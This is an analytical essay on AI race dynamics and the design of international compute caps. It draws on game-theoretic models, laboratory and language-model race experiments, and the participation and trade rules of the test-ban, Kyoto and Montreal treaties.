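The percentages illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's scenario and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would devote half their compute to research. The main version assumes that, at a given speed, the industry's total danger is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab brings its own danger, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which range from one lab to five.

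In Gan's model, one lab's restraint can also backfire as the number of labs grows. If one of two labs slows down slightly, the other slows down too. With three labs and Gan's main assumptions, a small slowdown by one has no effect on the others. With four labs and the same prize, the others would speed up if they weren't already at maximum speed. If one of three labs slows down more substantially, the other two also slow down, but by less. A common speed rule for all three would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, a much larger reduction than one lab's restraint achieves.

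### When the danger restrains the race

A race can also stop because the competitors fear a disaster. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger unless a firm goes beyond the level that safety research has reached, in which case both firms face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. Keeping pace with safety research is like obeying a cap that rises over time.

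A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own technology advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on how the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a level start is not.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at every point is not.

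In one of the paper's examples, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would do better if both paced. But against a rival that always races, a firm that slows down to let the rival catch up earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, less than the 0.3448 it would earn by continuing to race. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because a firm then gives up less by waiting for the research.

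Even when the hazard is high, the leader keeps racing if safety research is already far behind, because it would lose too much by waiting. In part of the middle range, pacing can last only if the firms' internal models become public soon enough, since a firm that races in secret can build a lead before its rival responds.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states considering a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe, C, can be greater than 1, which Armstrong and colleagues did not allow. In the main case, the winner gets all the benefits, and a state that races while its rival pauses is much more likely to win.

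If the two states are equally capable, a mutual pause becomes stable once C reaches about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and race otherwise. Above 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced.

This changes a good deal when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both made the same choice. Under the formulas, the leader then pauses whatever its rival does, even if catastrophe is no worse than losing. The state behind would not join the pause until C reached about 3.9, because racing is its only real chance of winning. A cap among leaders may therefore appeal least to followers, even though they are the states that most need to be restrained.

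The model has an awkward feature for anyone interested in caps, which is that one state still wins safely when both pause. Its moratorium works more like slow and perfectly safe development than like an agreement to build nothing above a ceiling. It also has only two players, as do both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models. Roussel and colleagues expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium, though they do not work this out. Extending their contest to more states of equal ability, with everything else unchanged, supports them:

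| Equal states | C at which a pause by all is stable | C at which a state pauses even if all others race |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 17.7 |

Adding a third state makes more difference than adding any later one, and the first threshold never rises above about 4.2. So twenty governments could still keep a pause, but only if each of them feared catastrophe enough and trusted the other nineteen.

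It is less clear how a third firm would affect Fudenberg and Koh's pacing result. Racing together might become less profitable, since each firm would lose ground to two rivals instead of one, which would make pacing more attractive. But a leader that slowed down would need both rivals to stop when they caught up.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. This is most plausible when an actor's own restraint hardly changes the risk. If somebody else is going to build the system anyway, the actor suffers the catastrophe whether or not it races, so the size of the catastrophe gives it no reason to stop. A pause can lower the total risk considerably in the two-player models, but one developer's pause might change almost nothing when there are fifty capable developers.

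### Experiments with people and language models

People don't always follow these calculations. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online to play companies in a two-player race. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied split it.

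Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback in which the winner, or anyone who tied for first place, lost everything. For a player who always chose unsafe, this chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose safe get 59 each. Two who always choose unsafe get about 61 each on average at the lowest risk level, slightly more than if both had chosen safe, but only 27 at the middle level and 7 at the highest.

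The experiment did not confirm its preregistered hypotheses. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often at 60 percent risk as at 90 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later exploratory analysis, when the players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of the participant choosing the unsafe option next by about 80 percent. The same analysis found that participants who had fallen behind tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

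If the same tendencies hold in larger races, the number of companies should matter, because in a race among twenty, nineteen are behind someone. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the game with language models as players and extended it to up to five companies. In the two-player version, the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for humans.

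In the larger races, which covered 180 games and 6,120 decisions, the models did not become steadily more reckless as companies were added:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% unsafe | 21.9% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% unsafe | 84.0% unsafe |

Pham and colleagues warn that these figures don't isolate the effect of group size, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts. In each round the companies divide a fixed benefit of 4, and each company that plays safe gives up 1. If everyone plays safe, each of three companies earns 0.33 a round, while each of five loses 0.2. Playing safe therefore becomes less profitable as the group grows, whatever the players think of their rivals.

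Such models may also not understand the game well. When Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Telling a model to be more or less tolerant of risk changed its behavior far more than adding companies did. Among the models tested this way, switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

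The human experiment gives some reason to expect that one visible breach of a cap would encourage others, and that trailing companies would be the most tempted. It provides little evidence of how often real developers would break a cap. The participants had no company, investors or government behind them, and they could not negotiate. The setback also affected only a player who finished first, so a loser had nothing to fear from the winner's recklessness. A closer test would need a disaster that ends the game for every player and an agreement that some players could refuse to sign.

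## Minimum-participation thresholds

In the twenty-developer example, a cap with more than four parties unravels because each party knows that the others would carry on without it. The standard remedy is a minimum-participation threshold, a clause under which the agreement binds nobody until enough actors, or the right ones, have joined. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have one. The ozone treaty, for instance, needed 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of consumption of the chemicals it restricted.

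### From signature to obligation

Negotiators agree on the cap and the threshold together. Governments then sign, which mostly signals intent, and later ratify, which formally commits them to obey. Until ratifications reach the threshold, each government may go on as before. The cap then takes effect, usually a few months later, on the same day for every state that has ratified. States that ratify later join a cap already in force.

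Suppose the twenty developers set the threshold at twenty, with b = 1 and c = 3.5 as before. If all of them join, each gets 16.5, and otherwise everyone gets zero. Signing is then safe. If another developer refuses, a signer gets zero, just as it would have without signing. If the other nineteen have signed, signing raises the last developer's payoff from 0 to 16.5. Without the threshold, a developer that held back alone would get 1 − 3.5 = −2.5.

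The clause helps in the same way with a weakest-link cap. In the earlier example, an actor facing twenty others had to be about 95.5 percent confident in each of them to comply. If the threshold is full participation, it can sign without that confidence, because it gives up nothing until all the others have signed. It still has to trust them to comply afterwards.

With a threshold of twelve, the twelve members get 8.5 each and the eight outsiders get 12 each. If one of the twelve refuses and the deal collapses, the refuser gets 0. Without the clause, the other eleven would have continued and the refuser would have got 11. Each needed signatory is therefore pivotal, meaning that its decision alone determines the outcome.

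| Threshold | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Average over all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 12 | 9.9 |
| 19 | 15.5 | 19 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 16.5 | no outsiders | 16.5 |

A minimum-participation clause that requires twelve signatories doesn't determine which twelve actors sign. If they decide in turn, as in Barrett's treaty game, the first to decide will stay out and the last twelve will sign. McEvoy tested this in the laboratory in *Not It* and found that players hurry to opt out when free riding is more profitable.

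A threshold below twenty can make sense because some actors may be unwilling to join on any terms. Suppose each of the twenty independently has a 95 percent chance of being willing, and all the willing ones sign. A threshold of twenty then succeeds only 36 percent of the time, while a threshold of eighteen succeeds 92 percent of the time and still gives each member at least 14.5. Accepting up to two holdouts for a better chance of agreement is a good trade for harms that add up, but it may be a terrible one for loss of control.

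### Whether the others would really walk away

If one of the twelve refuses, the other eleven are supposed to abandon the cap, but they would gain 7.5 each by keeping it among themselves. They can write a new agreement with a threshold of eleven. A refuser who foresees this expects a payoff of 11 instead of 0, so it refuses. The same reasoning applies to the eleven, then to the ten, and stops only at four, the number of participants before the clause was added. Threats to punish cheaters had the same problem, since the punishers would rather forgive.

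So the clause needs something to bind the signatories to it, which the example lacks. In *Modesty Pays*, Finus (2004) similarly criticizes models that assume some countries will cooperate whatever their incentives, because this assumption conflicts with the idea of a self-enforcing agreement. But Finus considers participation clauses a fruitful addition to the theory because they help to explain what real treaties contain.

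In practice, states can't easily replace one threshold with another. A new text would have to be negotiated and then approved by every parliament, and a legislature that accepted a cap because its country's main rival had joined may well reject one without that rival. This difficulty probably makes the threat somewhat credible. It might make the threat much more credible for a cap between the leading AI powers, because few members of the US Congress would vote for an American limit that China had rejected.

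A perfectly binding clause would also give holdouts more bargaining power. With a threshold of twenty and no way around it, the last actor to sign could demand nearly all of the others' gains, which are 16.5 each or 313.5 in total. If the other nineteen could go ahead without it, they would get 15.5 each, so its signature would be worth only 1 to each of them and it could demand at most 19 in total.

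Thresholds usually govern whether a treaty starts, not whether it survives. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement does not end just because membership falls below the number that brought it into force, unless the text says otherwise. One of the twelve could therefore ratify, help bring the cap into force, and then give notice of withdrawal, ending up with 11 instead of 8.5. The drafters could write that the cap lapses if membership drops below twelve, but the remaining eleven would then face the same temptation to keep the cap anyway.

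A cap needs more members if they have to pay to prevent cheating. McEvoy (2008) let members of laboratory coalitions break their commitments and made them pay for enforcement. Contributions fell, partly because a stable coalition now needed more members and partly because many members cheated. Contributions rose significantly when the rules required everyone to join. Verifying an AI cap would also cost money. If it cost each party 1 in the running example, c would rise to 4.5 and a worthwhile cap would need five parties instead of four.

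If the actors can't make a threshold credible, they can still attract members by asking less of each. Finus shows that modest targets can sometimes raise participation enough to leave the world better off, though never as well off as full cooperation would.

### Why future outsiders may vote for a threshold

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, ask why countries that intend to free ride would accept a clause designed to stop free riding. In their three-stage model, countries first choose the minimum number of members needed for the treaty to take effect. Each country then decides whether to sign. Finally, members and outsiders choose their actions, which for a pollution treaty means how much to emit. Countries anticipate the later stages, so they choose the threshold knowing who will sign under it.

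The result is a treaty that covers some of the countries, held together by a threshold that its members only just meet. The countries that will stay out agree to this too, and the table above suggests why. An outsider gets 4 when the cap has four members and 12 when it has twelve. A country certain to stay out would prefer a threshold of nineteen, the highest number the others can reach without it, because at twenty it would have to join or get nothing.

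This reasoning applies only to outsiders that benefit from the cap. A government that wanted no limit on AI could also vote for a very high threshold, hoping it would never be met. Support for a high threshold is therefore poor evidence that a state takes the danger seriously.

Climate negotiators seem to think along these lines. For *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), Kesternich surveyed delegates to the international climate talks. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power wanted a large number of members, while those from industrialized countries favored a small group of the largest emitters. Delegates from what Kesternich calls countries in transition preferred a low emissions threshold, which would let a treaty start without their signature. The outsiders in Carraro and colleagues' example also want a treaty that can start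 without them, but they would set the threshold as high as the others could meet.

### Six players and a vote

McEvoy and colleagues tested the idea with 72 people in groups of six. In each of twenty rounds, every player began with 10 units and could give them up to benefit the group. First the players spent a minute voting on how many members a coalition would need, from one to six. They could see each other's votes and change their own, and the most popular number won. They then had a minute to join or decline, with a running count on the screen. If enough joined, all members contributed, and otherwise nobody did.

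In one version of the game, each contribution gave every player 4.5, so the group did best if all six joined, and each player then ended the round with 27. In another version, contributions after the third added nothing. The best outcome was a coalition of three, whose members ended with 13.5 each while the three outsiders ended with 23.5 each. Two further versions gave some players more benefit than others, which made little difference to the results.

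| | Six members are best | Three members are best |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the best threshold | 61.1% | 43.1% |
| Rounds in which the group adopted it | 71.7% | 49.2% |
| Coalition formed once adopted | 95.4% | 47.5% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When everyone was needed, the clause worked very well, and groups earned 87.5 percent of the maximum. McEvoy and colleagues compare this with three similar experiments that had no such vote, in which groups earned 22, 57.9 and 60.5 percent.

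When three members were enough, players often prevented a deal that would have raised their earnings. In the identical-payoff version, a group that did nothing would have earned 54 percent of the maximum, and players achieved only about a third of the possible gain above that level. In 27.1 percent of votes, players chose a threshold of six, even though the last three contributions would be wasted. In 31 rounds, a group adopted the threshold of three but failed to form the coalition, and in 18 of these the player who blocked it had voted for that threshold.

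Selfish players would not behave like this, since each member of a three-person coalition gains 3.5 compared with no coalition. McEvoy and colleagues attribute the blocking to a dislike of inequality, because each member ends up 10 behind each of the three outsiders, or 6 behind the other five players on average. In their model, a player prefers no deal if each unit of that average gap bothers them more than losing about 0.58 units of money. Such a player may still vote for three, hoping that others will form the coalition.

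These figures come from the 2011 version of the study, which kept the same groups together. The 2015 version reshuffled the groups between rounds and reached the same conclusions. The players were strangers playing for small stakes, so the percentages are weak evidence of how governments would behave. But resentment of free riders is common in domestic politics, and a cap that visibly enriched a few companies outside it could lose support in the capped countries even while it made them safer.

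### Heads, shares and names

Treaties count participation in different ways. The simplest is a head count, which gives Tonga the same weight as China. Small states can easily meet a head-count threshold without restraining much of the activity the treaty covers, and a single large state cannot block it.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases for industrialized countries, could take effect only after 55 parties had ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36.1 percent, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Russia had 17.4 percent and the other industrialized countries together had 46.5 percent, so Russia could now block the treaty alone, although the text gave it no formal veto.

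Russia had little to lose by joining, because its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry and were far below its limit. It still did not ratify until November 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol took effect in February 2005. The share rule partly worked, since the treaty survived the loss of its largest member. But the 1990 baseline gave Russia a weight based on its emissions before the collapse, and the rule left out China entirely, though China became the world's largest emitter soon afterwards.

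The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can take effect only 180 days after 44 listed states have ratified it, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) explains. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, these states had nuclear power or research reactors when they negotiated the treaty. They include Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which each had a small research reactor and can therefore block the treaty from taking effect, as the United States can.

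Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine states: the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Russia's revocation reduced the number of required states that have ratified from 36 to 35, while the total number of parties kept rising.

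While waiting for the treaty to take effect, states have mostly behaved as if the ban applied. The Korea Times quotes Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organization, as saying that fewer than twelve of the more than 2,000 test explosions since 1945 took place in the past three decades. An agreement can apparently help establish a norm without taking legal effect, although states had other reasons to stop testing. But the norm has looked less secure since late 2025, when the United States and Russia both threatened to resume tests. The treaty's monitoring stations already operate, but nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. An AI cap would probably depend much more on inspections, because training runs produce no seismic waves that could be detected from a distance.

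A treaty can made its entry into force depend on ratification by named states if the list is short. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states, and it entered into force in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. France and China already had nuclear weapons, but their ratification was not required, and both joined in 1992. If the treaty had required all five nuclear powers to ratify, it might have taken more than two decades to enter into force.

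### Which measure would suit an AI cap

The AI treaty drafts offer little on this point. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, bans AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and takes effect 60 days after any two states ratify it, so Iceland and New Zealand could bring it into force. That rules out a deadlock like the test ban's, but it doesn't reassure a government that is afraid of restraining itself alone. In the running example, two parties would lose 1.5 each. The United States and China could get around this by agreeing privately to ratify on the same day, which would in effect set their own threshold.

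*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives states 120 days after the treaty enters into force to move their larger clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities. It has articles on revision and withdrawal but none on how many states must join for it to enter into force. Scher and colleagues come closest to naming the necessary states. They call US and Chinese participation key to any AI agreement, make those two countries the first members of its governing council, and want changes to require approval from as few parties as possible. They expect nearly all other states to follow.

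A threshold could instead require states that together hold, say, 90 percent of the world's AI compute. This gives weight to the states that could do the most, and no small state could block it. But someone would have to measure the total. Even if China vouched for all the untraced chips in its own total, Koopmanschap and Barten's count would still leave 17 percent of the world's advanced chips unassigned, so on those figures nobody could show that the parties had reached 90 percent. The drafters would also have to decide whether an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates counts toward the American share or the Emirati one.

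A high share may also be less reassuring than it sounds. Ten percent of the world's advanced chips is about two million. If one outsider could link them all, and each ran at half the peak speed of an H100, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in 17 minutes. They would reach a ceiling a thousand times higher in less than twelve days. In reality, many owners would hold these chips in many places, but a single owner would need only a small fraction of the chips to exceed a low ceiling. A share threshold therefore gives much less protection against a disaster that one developer can cause than against harms that grow with the amount of uncapped AI.

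Naming the leading developers would aim the clause at the companies that could pass the ceiling. This resembles the condition that Hassabis attached to a pause. However, companies can't ratify treaties, and a voluntary agreement among them may need more than a threshold. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) models competing firms that could agree to cut pollution. If firms inside and outside the agreement benefit equally, no agreement forms unless a regulator sets a target for the industry. If members benefit more than outsiders, an agreement can form, but only with a minimum-participation rule. AI companies are closer to the first case, because safety from a runaway AI system would reach everyone. Members might benefit more than outsiders if governments bought only from them.

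A list of companies leaves out those founded later. A list of leading developers from the end of 2022 would have omitted DeepSeek, xAI and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, which all started in 2023. Staff can also leave a listed company and start another. A list of states goes out of date more slowly, and governments can make rules for companies that don't exist yet. But it can miss a state that seemed unimportant when negotiators wrote the list and later offers foreign developers cheap power and light regulation. The test-ban treaty has a similar gap. The United Arab Emirates has opened nuclear power plants since 1996 but is not among the 44 states whose ratification the treaty requires.

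If states mainly fear restraining themselves alone, the best threshold is probably one that requires a short list of named states to join, perhaps only the United States and China, plus a modest minimum number of parties or share of compute. Each of the two could sign knowing that it would never be bound without the other. Third countries could still join later or stay out, so this threshold would do little by itself about a determined holdout. A longer list would cover more of the danger, but each added state could hold up the agreement by refusing to join.

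### When the threshold goes out of date

All of these measures describe the world on a particular date, but treaties take time to enter into force. The Kyoto Protocol took seven years. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, it would fall about two-thousandfold in seven years. Developers who were far below the cap when governments signed the treaty could be well above it before the treaty took effect.

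Shares of compute can change just as quickly. Suppose the signatories hold the required 60 percent of the world's compute but need a year to ratify. If their compute doubles in that year while everyone else's triples, they end up with half. A threshold based on shares at signing would still let the cap take effect, but it would cover less of the world's compute than intended.

The drafters could instead measure the share on the day of the last ratification. But outsiders could then delay the cap by buying chips, and signatories could hasten it by buying more, so the rule would encourage both to add compute. The drafters could also replace the list of named states with a test, such as requiring ratification by every state where someone has trained a model above a given size in the past year. That keeps the list current, but it gives each new entrant a veto over whether the treaty takes effect.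 *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* provides for a yearly conference to review how the treaty is working and whether to change its ceilings, since dangerous systems will need less compute over time. But the conference first meets after the treaty is in force, which is too late to correct a rule about when it takes effect.

Negotiators could also let the states that have ratified waive the threshold after a few years. The test-ban treaty has no such provision. Its supporters hold regular conferences on how to bring it into force. The latest conference declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, urges the nine missing states to ratify. A waiver would have let the other parties bring the treaty into force without them. But a government that prefers to stay out and knows a waiver is coming can wait for it instead of ratifying.

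## How the Montreal Protocol dealt with non-parties

A minimum-participation threshold can get a treaty started, but it does little about a state that is content to stay out. The parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, also agreed to stop trading the restricted chemicals with any state that neither joined nor kept to the same limits. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol.

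### What the treaty restricted

The original treaty covered five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and three related chemicals called halons. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, expanded foam and cleaned electronics, and halons put out fires. These chemicals are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. Sunlight breaks them apart there, and the chlorine and bromine they release destroy ozone. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, and more people get skin cancer and cataracts.

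The 1987 *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) required each party to freeze its production and consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut both by 20 percent from 1993 and by half from 1998. Later meetings tightened the schedule until rich countries had to end nearly all use by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

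A ton of CFCs does the same damage to the ozone layer wherever someone releases it, so a state outside the treaty could benefit from other countries' cuts while still using the cheap chemicals. There was also a risk of leakage, in which a chemical company would close its plant in a party state, open another in a non-party and sell the output back. Demand was also growing outside the rich world. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), China's consumption nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994 and India's nearly tripled.

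### The treaty's working parts

Article 16 required eleven ratifications covering two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption before the treaty could take effect. The United States, the European Community and Japan dominated that total, with 73 percent of the consumption of the twenty countries and blocs in the OECD's figures. The treaty took effect on January 1, 1989, the earliest date the text allowed.

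Article 4 dealt with outsiders, and its restrictions came in stages:

- From January 1990, parties had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-parties.
- From 1993, developing-country parties could no longer export the chemicals to non-parties. An amendment agreed in 1990 extended this ban to all parties.
- By May 1993, parties had to ban imports from non-parties of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.
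- The parties also promised to consider a ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs.

The treaty counted a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Until 1993, a party that made 100 tons and sold 30 to a non-party was counted as consuming 70. From 1993 it could no longer subtract sales to non-parties, so its consumption would be 100. Exporters therefore had a reason to press their customers to join.

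A state could avoid the trade bans without joining if it submitted data and a meeting of the parties found that it was complying fully. At first, this exemption covered only what the non-party sold to parties. The amended treaty, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), extends it to what the non-party buys. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) reports that a committee of the parties examined the data and helped decide which outsiders qualified. The bans therefore penalized states for using the chemicals freely, and a government with political reasons not to sign could still avoid them by complying.

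Article 5 let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person delay their cuts by ten years, provided they stayed below that figure. This allowance was generous enough that India and China, with about 1.9 billion people between them, could have increased their combined consumption by more than 500,000 tons a year. That would have offset most of the savings from halving consumption in all the other countries on the OECD's list, which were about 550,000 tons.

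Even so, India and China refused to join without money. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. The amended treaty also states that developing countries' ability to meet their obligations will depend on this help. The fund's projects were fairly cheap. In 1997 the World Bank's share of them, worth $250 million, was due to eliminate more than 50,000 tons of annual use of ozone-depleting substances, at about $5 per kilogram.

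### How a trade ban can change the choice

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls the trade restrictions the Montreal Protocol's main incentive to join and comply. The twenty-actor example can show how they work. As before, an actor gives up 3.5 by restraining itself, and its restraint gives everyone 1. Now suppose that any two actors also gain 0.25 each from trading the restricted good, and that parties refuse to trade it with non-parties. The payoffs below subtract any gains lost when trade stops.

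| Others that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.25 | 3 |
| 14 | 10.25 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 11.25 |
| 19 | 16.5 | 14.25 |

Without the ban, an actor always does better by 2.5 if it stays out. The ban makes joining the better choice once fifteen others have joined, and the remaining actors then follow. This leaves two stable outcomes, in which either nobody joins or everybody does. The OECD describes the same effect as an "accelerator factor", meaning that each new party shrinks the market left to the outsiders.

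If trade is worth more, the tipping point comes earlier, but in this example it never comes before ten of the other nineteen have joined. An actor that joins loses its trade with everyone still outside, so the parties have to be the larger market before the trade ban gives outsiders a reason to join. The ozone treaty's first parties accounted for most of the world's consumption. The Multilateral Fund then brought in India and China, and in the OECD's view this made joining the best choice for almost every other country.

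The parties must also be willing to carry out the threat. With nineteen parties and one holdout, each party loses 0.25 by refusing to trade, so all nineteen might prefer not to enforce the ban, just as they would forgive a cheater in the earlier examples. Barrett argues that leakage gives them a reason to enforce it. Suppose that open trade would let the holdout take over some of the parties' former production, and that each party would lose 0.4 as a result. Since this is more than the 0.25 it loses by refusing to trade, each party would enforce the ban for its own protection.

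This argument works much better for a narrow ban on the goods that cause the leakage than for general sanctions. Barrett warns that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe, and that countries may see broad trade restrictions as illegitimate and retaliate.

### Evidence that the threat worked

By 1997 the Montreal Protocol had 163 parties, and the 24 states still outside it had only about 120 million people in total. De Anzizu (2023), in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, notes that the protocol became the first environmental treaty with universal ratification when East Timor joined in 2009, and credits the trade provisions. Universal membership alone proves little, since nearly every state had also joined the UN's climate convention by 2008, and Barrett points out that the convention didn't require them to cut emissions. The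 protocol's membership is more impressive because its members had to give something up.

The timing suggests that money mattered as well as trade. The OECD says that, apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the parties agreed on the fund in 1990. This is somewhat overstated, since Britain's published list shows that Nigeria, Malaysia, Jordan, Tunisia and several others had joined by the end of 1989. But the list does not include India, China or South Korea, the countries most able to undo the cuts made elsewhere.

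South Korea is the best evidence that the trade threat worked. Its production of the restricted chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. Early estimates of what it would spend on adapting far exceeded what it could expect from the fund. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992. The OECD takes part of this account from a 1996 study by Brack, and adds that Korea had other reasons to join, including public concern about ozone and signs that multinational companies were abandoning CFCs.

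The possible ban on products made with CFCs threatened Korean electronics more than any other provision. In 1993, the year after Korea joined, a panel of experts advised against such a ban. CFCs used to clean electronics left no detectable trace, and testing for residues in other goods would have been very expensive. So Korea may have joined partly because of a threat that the parties could not have carried out.

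Barrett writes that the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions. That can't be literally true of the ban on importing the chemicals, which applied from January 1990, when several large countries were still outside the protocol. It's a better description of the ban on finished products, because the main producers had joined by the time it would have hurt them. The OECD found very few documented cases of factories moving abroad to escape the controls. The trade ban may have prevented such moves, though once almost every country had joined, factories had few places outside the controls to move to.

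The negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the trade measures. Some thought the main aim was to get as many countries as possible to join. Others thought it was to stop industry from migrating, and saw the extra members as a side effect. Under Barrett's theory the disagreement matters less, because the threat of trade measures attracted members partly because the measures were useful against migration.

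A state that had not ratified an amendment to the Montreal Protocol counted as a non-party for the chemicals that amendment added. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, estimated how regional trade agreements affected the ratification of four amendments. For the 1990 amendment, each trade agreement a country belonged to was associated with a 36 to 45 percent higher chance of ratifying in a given year, and each clause on ozone-depleting chemicals in those agreements with a further increase of about 22 to 30 percent. For the 1992 amendment, the increases were 14 to 33 percent per agreement and 34 to 180 percent per clause.

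These results suggest that countries ratified sooner when they had more trade to lose. Lundberg and colleagues did not test the 1987 treaty itself, because most countries had joined it before trade agreements began to include ozone clauses in 1994. A government's new interest in the environment might also explain both why it accepted such a clause and why it ratified an amendment. The trade threat did not make countries hurry much. Developing countries took an average of 6.9 years to ratify the original treaty and other countries took 4.7, though these averages may include states that did not exist in 1987.

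### Cheap substitutes and large benefits

The rival explanation is that the ozone problem was unusually easy. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a visible danger, agreement among scientists, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded costs for most countries. As in Barrett's earlier account of the ozone layer, cutting CFCs made sense for some influential states even if no other country made cuts. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in long-term benefits at a cost of $21 billion, and that unilateral cuts would still bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion.

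The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, as President Reagan noted in a remark quoted in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2019). Nine years later, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty of the kind that became the Kyoto Protocol.

The industry was also small and could switch to making substitutes. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, announced in 1986 that it could sell substitutes in volume within about five years, given enough incentive. Barrett notes that the companies making the old chemicals were the best placed to make the new ones. The treaty therefore gave these companies a market for substitutes as it closed the market for the old chemicals.

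But in 1987 manufacturers insisted that no affordable substitutes existed. The OECD reports that substitutes then arrived faster and at lower prices than anyone had expected. In 1989 DuPont estimated that methods using no fluorocarbons would replace 32 percent of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it raised the estimate to 49 percent. The treaty probably caused some of the savings by guaranteeing a market for substitutes, so the savings can't fully explain why countries agreed to it.

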